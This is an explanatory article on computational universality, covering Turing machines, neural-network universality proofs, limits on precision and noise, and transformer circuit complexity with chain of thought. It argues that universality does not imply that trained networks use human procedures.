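# Computational universality and whether trained neural networks use human procedures

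## What is the argument from universality to human-like procedures?

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on an unbounded tape. A machine is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can simulate every Turing machine, given enough time and memory. Ordinary programming languages are universal, and so are some kinds of artificial neural network, the family of systems that includes today's language models. A person who follows written rules with pencil and paper is also universal. One might infer that if networks and people can run the same procedures, a network that has learned to do what people do may also do it the way people do.

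### Turing machines

The mathematician Alan Turing introduced his machines in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) to settle a question in logic. David Hilbert had asked for a general method to determine whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable (*Entscheidungsproblem* is German for "decision problem"). To prove that no such method exists, Turing had to define exactly what a method is. His machine has a tape divided into squares, each of which can hold one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. Its state and the scanned symbol determine which symbol the head writes, which way it moves, and which state comes next.

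An adding machine from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* shows how little this takes. A row of n + 1 ones stands for the number n, so a single 1 means zero, and a 0 on the tape separates the two numbers. In state 1 the machine replaces the first 1 with a 0, steps right and enters state 2. In state 2 it moves right across the 1s until it meets a 0, turns that 0 into a 1, steps right and enters state 3. In state 3 it moves left across the 1s until it meets a 0, then steps right into state 4. In state 4 it replaces one more 1 with a 0, steps right and halts. The complete run for 1 + 1 takes eight steps (bold marks the scanned square):

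| Steps taken | State | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | **1** 1 0 1 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 **1** 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 1 **0** 1 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 1 1 **1** 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 1 **1** 1 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 **1** 1 1 1 |
| 6 | 3 | **0** 1 1 1 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 **1** 1 1 1 |
| 8 | halt | 0 0 **1** 1 1 |

The three remaining 1s stand for the number 2. The machine gets this result by closing the gap between two rows of marks and removing two marks from the left, without using a table of sums.

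Unlike a real computer, this model has an endless tape and no time limit. Some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply, so "computable" here means computable in principle.

### The universal machine and the Church-Turing thesis

The adding machine does one job, but Turing also designed a single machine that can do the job of any other without being modified. The other machine's rules are written on its tape as a string of letters. In Turing's code, a state is the letter D followed by some number of As, and a symbol is D followed by some number of Cs. If 0 doubles as the blank symbol, the adding machine's first rule (in state 1, on reading a 1, write 0, move right, go to state 2) becomes DADCDRDAA. The universal machine keeps the list of rules in one region of its tape and a running record of the simulated machine's tape, head position and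 state in another. It finds the rule that matches the latest entry in the record, writes the next entry according to that rule, and repeats.

The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever an "effective method" can. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that produces the result in finitely many steps, and that a person could carry out with only paper and pencil and without insight or ingenuity. The logician Alonzo Church independently arrived at an equivalent proposal. B. J. Copeland reviews the evidence for the thesis in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Every effectively calculable function that anyone has checked is computable by a Turing machine, and many very different attempts to define calculability have picked out the same class of functions. Turing thought that all arguments for the thesis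 ultimately appealed to intuition, but Saul Kripke and several others have since argued that it can be proved.

The Church-Turing thesis concerns which functions a machine can compute, not how it computes them. Church's lambda calculus works by repeatedly substituting expressions, while a Turing machine moves back and forth along a tape. Logicians treat the two as equivalent because they compute the same functions, but this doesn't imply that they go through the same steps.

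### The clerk with squared paper

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated by rote for a living. Thousands of them worked in business, government and research, and the Turing machine is an idealised version of one. Turing pictured the clerk working on paper ruled into squares like a child's arithmetic book, then argued that a single strip of squares would do as well as a page. The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody can see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number without comparing them digit by digit. The clerk can shift their gaze only a bounded distance at a time and change only one symbol at a time. The clerk also has finitely many "states of mind", because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. Given those limits, Turing could match each state of mind with a state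 of a machine, so that the machine could do the clerk's work.

If the clerk has only finitely many states of mind, the clerk must write down any intermediate results that can grow without limit. Turing took this to an extreme with a clerk who does one step per sitting and leaves a note of instructions for the next. The note and the symbols on the tape then hold the entire state of the calculation. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is "in effect a universal machine". Human memory is finite, so a person without paper can't simulate every Turing machine, and neither can a person with limited time. The same qualification applies to a laptop, whose memory is also finite. The discipline is also a condition, because Turing's analysis covers people who follow rules without using their judgement, which is only part of what people do when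 they solve problems.

### Neural networks

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit has an activation, which is just a number. A unit multiplies each activation that reaches it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function f to the total:

a = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …)

Input units receive the problem, output units carry the answer, and hidden units lie between them. Engineers normally train the network rather than choose its weights themselves. A learning algorithm, usually backpropagation, compares the network's outputs with target outputs and adjusts the weights a little at a time to shrink the difference. The question of what procedure a trained network uses arises because training produces a very large collection of numbers, and nobody has written down the procedure that those numbers carry out. A Turing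 machine's procedure, by contrast, is its rules, which anyone can read.

In a feedforward network, activation flows only from input to output. A recurrent network has loops, so earlier activations affect later ones, which gives it a kind of memory. Most current language models use a feedforward design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, the processing of a token can draw on the tokens before it. Each run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token, which the model adds to the text before running again. Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text becomes part of the input to later passes. A model can use it somewhat as the clerk used squared paper.

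### One function, two algorithms

The school method for adding 38 and 47 starts with the right-hand digits. Since 8 and 7 make 15, you write 5 and carry 1. Then 3, 4 and the carried 1 make 8, which gives 85. Many adults doing the sum in their heads would instead round 38 up to 40, add 47 to get 87, and subtract 2. This also gives 85, but it goes through 40 and 87, which the school method never produces, and it involves no carrying. The adding machine described above would reach the same total by joining a row of 39 marks to a row of 48.

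A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs. An algorithm, or procedure, consists of the steps and intermediate results by which a system gets from input to output. The three methods are different algorithms that compute the same function.

The vision scientist David Marr (1982) built this distinction into an influential scheme for explaining any system that processes information, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level describes what the device computes and why. It computes addition because our sense of a fair bill requires it. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The middle level describes how the device represents numbers and what algorithm it uses to add them, such as Arabic numerals with carrying. The bottom level is the hardware.

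The choice of representation affects which tasks are easy. The numerals 37, 100101 and XXXVII all stand for thirty-seven, but powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic notation and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is laborious in Roman numerals.

Marr stressed that the levels constrain one another only loosely. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as a cash register, although one runs on neurons and the other on wires and transistors. So the physical difference between brains and computer chips does not rule out a shared procedure. Nor does the fact that two systems both add correctly show that they use the same method. Marr did think that hardware influences the choice of method. Connections in a brain outnumber nerve cells by roughly ten thousand to one, while in the computers of his day connections and logic gates were about equally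 numerous, so highly parallel methods suited brains better than those machines.

### The argument

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human thought is computable: a Turing machine could carry out any procedure by which people solve problems.
2. Some neural networks can compute anything that a Turing machine can compute.
3. So some neural networks can run the procedures that people use.
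4. So a trained network that matches human performance on a task does run the procedure that people use.

The first premise claims more than the Church-Turing thesis, although writers often confuse the two. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland collects examples from John Searle, Paul and Patricia Churchland and others, who took the thesis to show that a computer could simulate the brain. The thesis limits what a person can calculate by rote, not what the person's neurons can do. Even if the brain follows a regular pattern, a Turing machine might not be able to simulate it, because there are well-defined functions that no Turing machine can compute, such as the function that gives 1 for each Turing machine that eventually halts and 0 for each that runs forever. Copeland considers it an open question whether a completed neuroscience will need such functions.

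The positive case for the premise rests on a theory of the mind, not on a theorem. *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Michael Rescorla's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the classical version of this theory, which holds that reasoning and decision-making literally are computations much like a Turing machine's. Its defenders allow for finite memory, many operations at once and some randomness. For long addition, or any other procedure that a teacher can write out in full, the premise holds without any such theory.

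Theorems support the second premise, but only under conditions on memory, time and numerical precision that differ between recurrent networks and transformers. If both premises hold, the third statement is reasonable. A universal machine can reproduce another machine's successive configurations as well as its answers, so a network that simulates a universal machine could in principle carry out a human procedure step by step.

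The fourth statement does not follow from the third, because the third is about what networks can do and the fourth is about what they do. Universality describes what a system could do with some setting of its weights or some program on its tape, not which setting or program it actually has. Turing's clerk can follow any rule book, so knowing that the clerk is universal does not help us work out which book the clerk is using. The fourth statement's reference to human-level performance does not help either, since the school method and the rounding method give identical answers to every sum. To reach the conclusion, a defender needs a further premise, such as that only one procedure could perform as people do within realistic limits, or that training steers networks towards the human one. Either premise could be true of some tasks, but neither follows from universality.

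Cognitive scientists have argued over a similar question since the 1980s. Rescorla describes two ways of understanding neural networks as models of the mind, which Steven Pinker and Alan Prince distinguished. On the "implementationist" view, a network is the lower-level machinery that carries out a Turing-style procedure, much as logic gates carry out a program. On the "eliminative" view, the network replaces such procedures, and there is no rule-following program at a higher level. Both camps can accept that networks can implement Turing machines, so the theorem does not show which view is right.

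Whether a network uses a human procedure matters for predicting what it will do. A system that adds by carrying will tend to fail by dropping a carry, most often in sums with many of them, whereas a system that works by rounding will make different errors. The question matters even more to researchers who examine a network's activations to understand it, because they have to begin with some idea of what to look for. If the network uses the school method, some part of its activations should represent the carried 1. If it uses another method, there may be no such representation, and a researcher who expects one may mistake an unrelated pattern for it. Researchers run the same risk when they look for less precise human concepts, such as a goal, a plan or a reason. Whether those concepts fit a network's internals depends on the procedure that training has produced, which universality does not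 determine.

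## How were neurons and recurrent networks shown to match Turing machines?

Mathematicians took almost fifty years to prove the argument's second premise, that some neural networks can compute anything a Turing machine can. The first model neurons, in 1943, could carry out logic but needed an external tape to match a Turing machine. In the early 1990s, a construction put the whole tape inside the network by encoding it as the digits of two fractions. This works only if the network can store those fractions with unlimited precision. Later results describe what networks can compute with limited precision.

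### Neurons as logic gates

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts produced the first model. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated a neuron as a unit that either fires or stays silent at each of a series of equal time steps. Each unit has a threshold, and it fires if at least that many of its excitatory inputs, and none of its inhibitory inputs, fired at the step before. The wiring and the thresholds never change. The paper also proves that some more realistic rules, such as inhibition that only raises the threshold, give networks that compute the same things, though not always in the same time.

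Suppose a unit has two excitatory inputs, a and b. With a threshold of 2, it fires only if both inputs fired, so it computes "a and b". With a threshold of 1, it computes "a or b". If a excites the unit and b inhibits it, then with a threshold of 1 it computes "a and not b".

These gates can add two binary digits, a and b. An "and" unit computes the carry. For the right-hand digit of the sum, one unit computes "a and not b", another computes "b and not a", and an "or" unit combines the two. When a and b are both 1, the carry unit fires, but a and b each block the unit that the other excites, so the right-hand digit is 0. The result is 10, which is binary for 2.

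The paper's example is an illusion of temperature. A cold object that touches the skin for only a moment feels warm, but one that stays longer feels cold. In the net for this illusion, a relay unit delays the signal from a cold receptor by one step, and other units compare the delayed signal with the current one. A "heat" neuron fires if the cold lasted for one step, and a "cold" neuron fires if it lasted for two.

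McCulloch and Pitts could combine gates and delays in this way to build a net for any logical formula about recent inputs, provided the formula is false when all the inputs are silent, because no unit can fire in a net with no activity. They could also build indefinitely many different nets for the same formula. They applied this to psychiatry, concluding that "inference from any sample of overt behavior to nervous nets is not unique". So the paper that founded the field already contained the difficulty with the last step of the argument from universality.

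Loops give these nets a memory too. A unit that excites itself will fire forever after a single input, which stores one bit. But loops alone do not make the nets universal. Near the end of their paper, McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a net with a tape and the means to scan, move and write on it can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. Without the tape, a net with loops can compute only some of them. They described this as easy to show and gave no proof. The net replaces the machine's table of rules, or the clerk's finitely many states of mind. It still needs the tape, which serves as the clerk's paper.

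### Turing's unorganised machines

Turing sketched a different kind of network in the same 1948 report in which he called a man with pencil and paper a universal machine. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) describe it in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*. An "unorganised machine" starts out as a collection of identical units, each of which takes its inputs from two others picked at random. A unit's next state is 1 minus the product of their states, so it outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. This is a NAND ("not and") gate, and NAND gates alone are enough to build any logical function.

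Turing put a switch on every connection so that an outside trainer could organise the network by setting the switches. In one position the switch inverts the signal, and in the other it sends a constant 1, which in effect cuts the connection. Turing claimed that, given enough units, some setting of the switches would turn the network into a universal machine "with a given storage capacity".

Turing gave no proof, and Copeland and Proudfoot argue that the claim is false as stated, because a network with these switches can't compute some simple functions, such as "a or b but not both". Putting two switches in series on every connection would fix this. Even then, the claim covers only networks with fixed storage, so a longer tape would require a larger network.

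Turing had no algorithm for setting the switches, and he regarded finding one as a central problem. He did report some success training another device, a Turing machine with a mostly blank table of rules. As it ran, the machine filled the blanks at random. A "pleasure" signal from the trainer made these tentative entries permanent, and a "pain" signal cancelled them. Working on paper, Turing trained one of these machines, which had an external tape for memory, to become a universal machine.

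### The limit on finite networks

The logician Stephen Kleene showed that, without a tape, a net of threshold units can detect exactly the patterns of past input that a finite automaton can, where the net detects a pattern by making a given unit fire. His report, *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (Kleene, 1951), appeared in print in 1956. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed, finite number of states and no other memory. A net of N threshold units is a finite automaton because each unit is either firing or silent, so the whole net has at most 2^N states.

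A net with a fixed number of units cannot always tell whether two rows of 1s are equally long when it receives them one after the other, separated by a 0. Ten units, for example, have 1,024 possible states. The first row could have any length from 0 to 1,024, which is 1,025 possibilities, so at least two of these lengths must leave the net in the same state. The net will then respond identically in both cases, and for some second row it will be wrong in one of them. More units only let the net handle longer rows before it fails. A Turing machine can do the task by going back and forth along the tape and crossing off the 1s in pairs. Kleene added an appendix with another example of a pattern that is computable but that no finite automaton can recognize.

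A small, fixed net of threshold units can carry out some human procedures. It can add numbers of any length by the school method if their digits arrive in pairs, starting from the right. The net only has to store the carry, which is either 0 or 1, from one column to the next. It can't do long multiplication for numbers of any length, because the intermediate results grow with the numbers.

### A tape inside two fractions

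Kleene's limit applies because threshold units have only two possible activations. A unit whose activation can be any fraction between 0 and 1 has infinitely many possible states. In 1987 Jordan Pollack argued that a network with such activations is universal, but his design mixed two kinds of units and had to multiply activations together. He conjectured that the multiplication was necessary. *Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) disproved this with a universal network of fewer than 100,000 identical units that only add up weighted inputs. The network encoded the tape so inefficiently that it ran exponentially slower than the machine it simulated. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) then described a much smaller and faster network.

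The units are standard, except that each also adds a constant to its total. Each unit then applies a function that changes totals below 0 to 0 and totals above 1 to 1, and leaves totals in between unchanged. All the weights are rational numbers, meaning ordinary fractions.

The network stores bits in stacks. A stack is a pile to which you can add or remove items only at the top. If it holds the bits b₁, b₂, …, bₖ, with b₁ on top, then a single activation q represents the whole stack:

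q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + … + (2bₖ + 1)/4ᵏ

In base 4, this is a number whose digits after the point are 1 for each 0 in the stack and 3 for each 1. An empty stack is 0. The stack 1, 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Each stack operation is then a little arithmetic on q:

| Operation | Formula | For the stack 1, 0 (q = 13/16) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit | clip(4q − 2) | clip(5/4) = 1 |
| Test for an empty stack | clip(4q) | clip(13/4) = 1, so not empty |
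| Pop (remove the top bit) | 4q − (2 × top + 1) | 13/4 − 3 = 1/4, the code for the stack 0 |
| Push a bit b | q/4 + (2b + 1)/4 | for b = 1, 13/64 + 3/4 = 61/64, the code for 1, 1, 0 |

In the base-4 code, every stack with a 0 on top has a value from 1/4 up to 1/2, and every stack with a 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4. This gap lets one unit that clips a weighted sum read the top bit exactly, no matter what lies underneath. Ordinary binary fractions have no such gap. For example, 0.1000 and 0.0111 differ in their top digit but are close in value, and longer fractions can be arbitrarily close, so the unit could not reliably separate them. The base-4 code also distinguishes an empty stack from a stack of 0s.

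Two stacks make a tape. One holds the squares to the left of the head, with the nearest square on top, and the other holds the scanned square and everything to its right. When the head moves right, the network pops a symbol from the right stack and pushes the newly written symbol onto the left one. The adding machine from the previous section, working on 1 + 1, starts like this:

| Steps taken | State | Left stack, top first | Value | Right stack, top first | Value |
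|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | empty | 0 | 1 1 0 1 1 | 991/1024 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 0 1 1 | 223/256 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 0 | 13/16 | 0 1 1 | 31/64 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 1 0 | 61/64 | 1 1 | 15/16 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 0 | 13/16 | 1 1 1 | 63/64 |

The network also has to choose the right operation at each step, and it has to do so without multiplying activations. It does this by subtracting enough to push the unwanted results below zero, where the clipping removes them. Suppose a control signal c is 1 when the network should pop the stack and 0 when it should leave the stack alone. The new value of q is

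clip(4q − 2 × top + 3c − 4) + clip(q − c)

If the stack is 1, 0 and c = 1, the first term is 1/4 and the second is 0, so the network pops the stack. If c = 0, the first term is 0 and the second is 13/16, so the stack stays the same.

The network takes four steps to simulate one step of the machine. In the first, some units read the top of each stack and test whether the stack is empty. In the second, a large bank of units detects the current combination of machine state and stack readings. In the third, the network computes the next state and the result of the required operation on each stack, and clips the results of the other operations to zero. In the fourth, it adds the results for each of the two stacks to get that stack's new value.

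The bank that detects combinations takes up most of the network, because each of the two stacks has three possible readings (empty, 0 or 1), giving nine combinations for every machine state. The simulation takes 12s + 30 units, where s is the number of machine states. Another 4 units count time, 5 take in the input and 11 deliver the output, for a total of 12s + 50. Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that a universal machine with two stacks needs 84 states, and 12 × 84 + 50 gives their reported figure of 1,058 units.

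They called this a very conservative estimate. Siegelmann and Sontag's 1995 journal version reduced the number to 886 units and no longer needed four network steps for each machine step. *Nine switch-affine neurons suffice for Turing universality* (Siegelmann and Margenstern, 1999) cites later designs with 96 and 25 units. The paper's own network has nine units, but these are a more powerful type that can multiply inputs, and the network simulates its Turing machine much more slowly.

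Kilian and Siegelmann (1996), in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, proved that networks are also universal when the clipping function is replaced by the smooth S-shaped function then common in practice. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, adapted the 1990s proof to encoder-decoder networks, in which one recurrent network takes in a sequence and another produces a sequence in response. They also proved a separate result for transformers. In all of these proofs, a mathematician chooses the weights without training the network.

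Universality also limits what anyone can predict about a network. No algorithm can determine which Turing machines halt, and because recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines, a similar limit applies to them. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that no algorithm can determine, for every network of their type, whether a particular unit's activation will ever be 0, or whether the network will ever settle into a constant state. For threshold networks, an algorithm can answer both questions by running the network until a state repeats, because there are only finitely many states.

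### The cost in precision

The construction has a fixed number of units, but it stores the tape in the digits of their activations, so a longer tape needs more digits. Each symbol on a stack takes up one base-4 digit, or two bits. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so it can hold a stack of about 26 symbols. If the network pushes another symbol, rounding starts to destroy the ones at the bottom, which represent the squares farthest from the head. Software can store fractions with arbitrarily many digits, but the activations then take up more memory as the stacks grow.

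The requirement is much harder to meet if the activation is a physical quantity, such as a voltage, because a stack of 1,000 symbols needs a voltage accurate to about one part in 10^602. Siegelmann and Margenstern accept that a continuous range of activations may not describe reality, and present their network as a mathematical idealisation.

#### Real-valued weights

With unlimited precision, networks become more powerful than Turing machines if their weights can be any real numbers, including those whose digits never end or repeat. Suppose all Turing machines are listed in some order, and an endless string of bits has a 1 in the nth place if the nth machine halts when it starts on a blank tape, and a 0 otherwise. The stack code can encode the whole string as one number, which becomes a weight in the network. To find out whether the 500th machine halts, the network copies the weight into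 a stack, pops 499 symbols and reads the next one. It can do the same for every machine in the list, which no Turing machine can.

Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog computation via neural networks*, proved that networks with real weights can compute any function in exponential time. In polynomial time (where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), they can solve the problems in the class P/poly. An ordinary computer can also solve these problems in polynomial time if it gets a reasonably short piece of advice, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. In the network, the digits of the weights supply this advice, which can be uncomputable, like the list of machines that halt.

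This extra power comes entirely from information already in the weights. Nobody could write down the weight in the halting example without first knowing which machines halt. With rational weights, a Turing machine can simulate the network in turn, so the two have the same power. This is the version that supports the second premise.

#### Noise

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise in the activations reduces networks of this kind to finite automata. Activations lie in a bounded range, and noise makes values that are too close together impossible to distinguish reliably. Only a finite number of reliably different states remain, so Kleene's limit applies again. Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann (2003), in *On probabilistic analog automata*, showed that under very mild conditions a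 noisy analog machine can likewise recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise.

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, is worse because, although usually small, it can be very large at any step. Maass and Sontag, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions cannot recognize arbitrary regular languages*, proved that recurrent networks with such noise can't even do everything a finite automaton can. A large disturbance eventually wipes out whatever the network has stored, so a reliable answer can depend only on a limited number of recent inputs. These networks therefore can't reliably do school addition on numbers of unlimited length. In 99999 + 00001, the carry from the rightmost column determines the leftmost digit, and the run of 9s in between can be any length.

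These theorems are about inputs of unlimited length. A noisy network may still work on every input it receives in practice if disturbances are rare enough. Digital hardware also removes most of this noise by rounding each signal to the nearest permitted value, so rounding is a more relevant limit than noise for networks on ordinary chips.

#### Fixed precision

A network with N activations of b bits each has at most 2^(bN) states, so by Kleene's reasoning it is a finite automaton. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, proved a more exact result for two common designs, simple recurrent networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs). With fixed precision, these networks can recognise all the regular languages and no others.

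This restriction is weaker than it may seem. A network with 1,000 activations of 16 bits each has up to 2^16,000 states, and a laptop is a finite automaton too. How a network can use its states matters more in practice. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) compared GRUs with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), another common type of recurrent network. An LSTM has memory cells that can go up or down by 1 at each step, so it can count as high as its number format allows. A GRU keeps its memory values between −1 and 1, where counting requires ever finer distinctions. The researchers trained both types to recognise strings such as aaabbb, in which a run of a's is followed by the same number of b's. The LSTMs learned to count and coped with longer strings than the GRUs did. Both types are universal in an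 idealised form with unlimited precision, so one could not have predicted this difference from their universality.

A network whose units each store a fixed number of bits can still be universal if it can add units. Chung and Siegelmann (2021), in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, used memory modules that add units when a stack gets longer and release them when it shrinks. A network of 54 units with these modules can simulate a universal Turing machine in time proportional to the machine's own running time. The unlimited memory is again outside the fixed part of the network, as it was for McCulloch and Pitts, but it consists of added units instead of a tape.

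### The universal approximation theorem

People sometimes cite a different theorem as evidence that neural networks can compute anything. George Cybenko proved one version in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another that year. The theorem concerns continuous functions on a bounded region, such as all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. For any such function and any margin of error above zero, some feedforward network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region.

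The case of a function of one variable shows how this could work. A unit with a very large weight switches abruptly from about 0 to about 1 at some point in the input range. Subtracting one such unit from another that switches slightly earlier produces a narrow block. A row of blocks of different heights can approximate any continuous curve, much as a bar chart can. A smaller error requires narrower blocks and therefore more units.

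The universal approximation theorem covers a fixed number of inputs within fixed bounds, whereas a Turing machine must handle inputs of every length, so the theorem does not establish universality in Turing's sense. The approximating network may also need more units as the margin of error shrinks, while the universal network always has 1,058. The theorem guarantees nothing about the approximating network's output outside the chosen region.

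The theorem also implies nothing about procedures, because it concerns only how close a network's outputs come to the right values. The row of blocks is in effect a table of answers. A network can compute some functions without such a table. For example, if two activations represent two quantities, one unit with both weights equal to 1 and no clipping adds them exactly, without using digits or carrying.

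## When is a transformer or language model universal?

A transformer that answers in one forward pass is not universal, because its number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take. An idealised transformer becomes universal if it can write unlimited intermediate text. If that text is limited, what the transformer can compute depends on how many steps it writes. Networks with random weights can also be part of a universal system, so universality does not have to come from training.

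### One forward pass

The recurrent networks of the previous section could run for as long as a calculation required, but a transformer has no loops. In each layer, a mechanism called attention scores every available token and averages the tokens' activations, weighted by those scores. A small feedforward network processes the result and passes it to the next layer. Information therefore goes through at most as many stages as there are layers. A longer text adds more calculations within each layer but doesn't add layers.

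William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this observation into a theorem in 2023, and *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from that theorem. It compares a forward pass to a Boolean circuit, an arrangement of logic gates without loops. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for every input length n takes a family of circuits, one for each n. TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve when the circuits' depth (the longest path from an input to the output) stays below the same limit for every n and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

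Gates in these circuits can have any number of inputs. The circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 if more of their inputs are 1 than 0. Majority gates can count. For example, a majority gate can test whether at least 7 of 20 bits are 1 if it takes the 20 bits plus seven extra inputs that are always 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that everything a transformer can compute in one forward pass lies in TC0 if it has a fixed number of layers and its precision in bits is proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. That is enough precision to number each token, since 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 positions. The attention score between two tokens depends on a few short numbers, so a circuit can look it up in a table whose size is polynomial in n. Averaging over the tokens requires adding n short numbers, which majority gates can do in constant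 depth. Each layer therefore adds constant depth, and because the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit has constant depth, as TC0 requires.

This reasoning doesn't apply to Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, because their unlimited precision would require an infinite table. With constant precision, a forward pass is even weaker. According to *LED* (2026), a paper on a different kind of language model, it falls within AC0, a class defined like TC0 but without majority gates.

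TC0 contains some problems that look sequential, such as addition. In the school method, each carry depends on the one before it, but each can also be worked out directly from the digits. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to 9. In 99999 + 00001, the rightmost column adds up to 10 and the others to 9, so every column except the rightmost receives a carry. A circuit can test this condition for all columns at once, at a depth that doesn't depend on the length of the numbers. A transformer could therefore add long numbers in one pass, but if they have far more digits than it has layers, it must use some parallel method because it can't work through the columns one at a time.

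### A problem that probably needs more than one pass

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each of n instructions rearranges them. The task is to work out the final order. A person would probably follow the cups through one instruction at a time. Mathematicians call this a word problem. The version used by He and colleagues allows only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, which form a group called A5.

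No known family of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits solves this problem. Circuits whose depth grows with log n can solve it by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one remains. For 128 instructions this takes seven rounds. The problem therefore belongs to NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth proportional to log n and at most two inputs per gate. NC1 contains TC0. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC1, so it lies outside TC0 if the two classes differ.

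As of early December 2026, nobody has proved this separation, though *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes it as widely believed. Researchers are a long way from a proof. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), there are no known lower bounds for explicit problems once TC0 circuits are deeper than a small constant. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) list as open the even more basic question of whether any problem in NEXP lies outside TC0. NEXP is the vast class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

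OpenAI's work on circuits in 2026 has not closed this gap. One result gives a stronger lower bound for depth-three circuits in the weaker class AC0, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) builds on it. A second result concerns general circuits, but independent specialists have yet to confirm it. According to Fakti.bg's news report *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed this result in a long preprint on matrix multiplication. They read the proof as implying that a circuit needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a, to check a list of n items for duplicates. Even if this bound is correct, it will not separate TC0 from NC1, because constant-depth circuits can check for duplicates by comparing every pair at once.

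He and colleagues tested the limit by training small transformers on word problems with 8 to 128 instructions. On the A5 version, guessing is right one time in 60. Models that wrote down the running result after each instruction solved every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased this text before the answer. Models trained without intermediate text did well only on short inputs, though those with more layers handled longer ones. The theoretical prediction that one-pass accuracy falls to chance on long inputs must depend on an unproven assumption, since an unconditional proof would separate TC0 from NC1.

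The limit applies when inputs grow while the network stays the same. A large model may have enough layers to solve, in one pass, every instance of a sequential problem that users give it.

### What written steps add

Each token in a chain of thought becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so a chain of 100 tokens gives a language model 100 forward passes in sequence.

A very short chain adds little, because there are few possible chains for a circuit to check. *LED* notes that a transformer that writes a number of steps proportional to log n stays within TC0, or within AC0 if its precision is constant. If the model chooses between two symbols at each step, there are only 1,024 possible chains of 10 steps, and for log n steps the number of chains grows only as a power of n. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether the model would have written each symbol given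 the ones before it, and keep the one chain that passes.

#### How a chain replaces the tape

Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers are universal by using one to simulate a Turing machine directly, with its growing sequence of outputs taking the place of the tape. Each output records one action of the machine (the symbol it wrote, the direction it moved and the state it entered). The transformer reconstructs what it needs from these records and never stores the current tape.

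The adding machine from the first section shows how this works. Its first four actions on 1 + 1 are as follows:

| Action | Symbol written | Move | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | right | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | right | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | left | 3 |

To produce the fifth action, the transformer must determine which symbol the head is scanning. Attention can average the moves, counting right as +1 and left as −1, which gives 1/2. Multiplying by the four actions gives 2, so the head is two squares to the right of its starting point. A second use of attention finds the latest action on that square, action 3, which wrote a 1. The machine is in state 3 and scanning a 1, although the original input had a 0 on that square. The feedforward part applies the matching rule, and the transformer outputs the next action, having used the record of earlier actions much as Turing's clerk used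 written notes.

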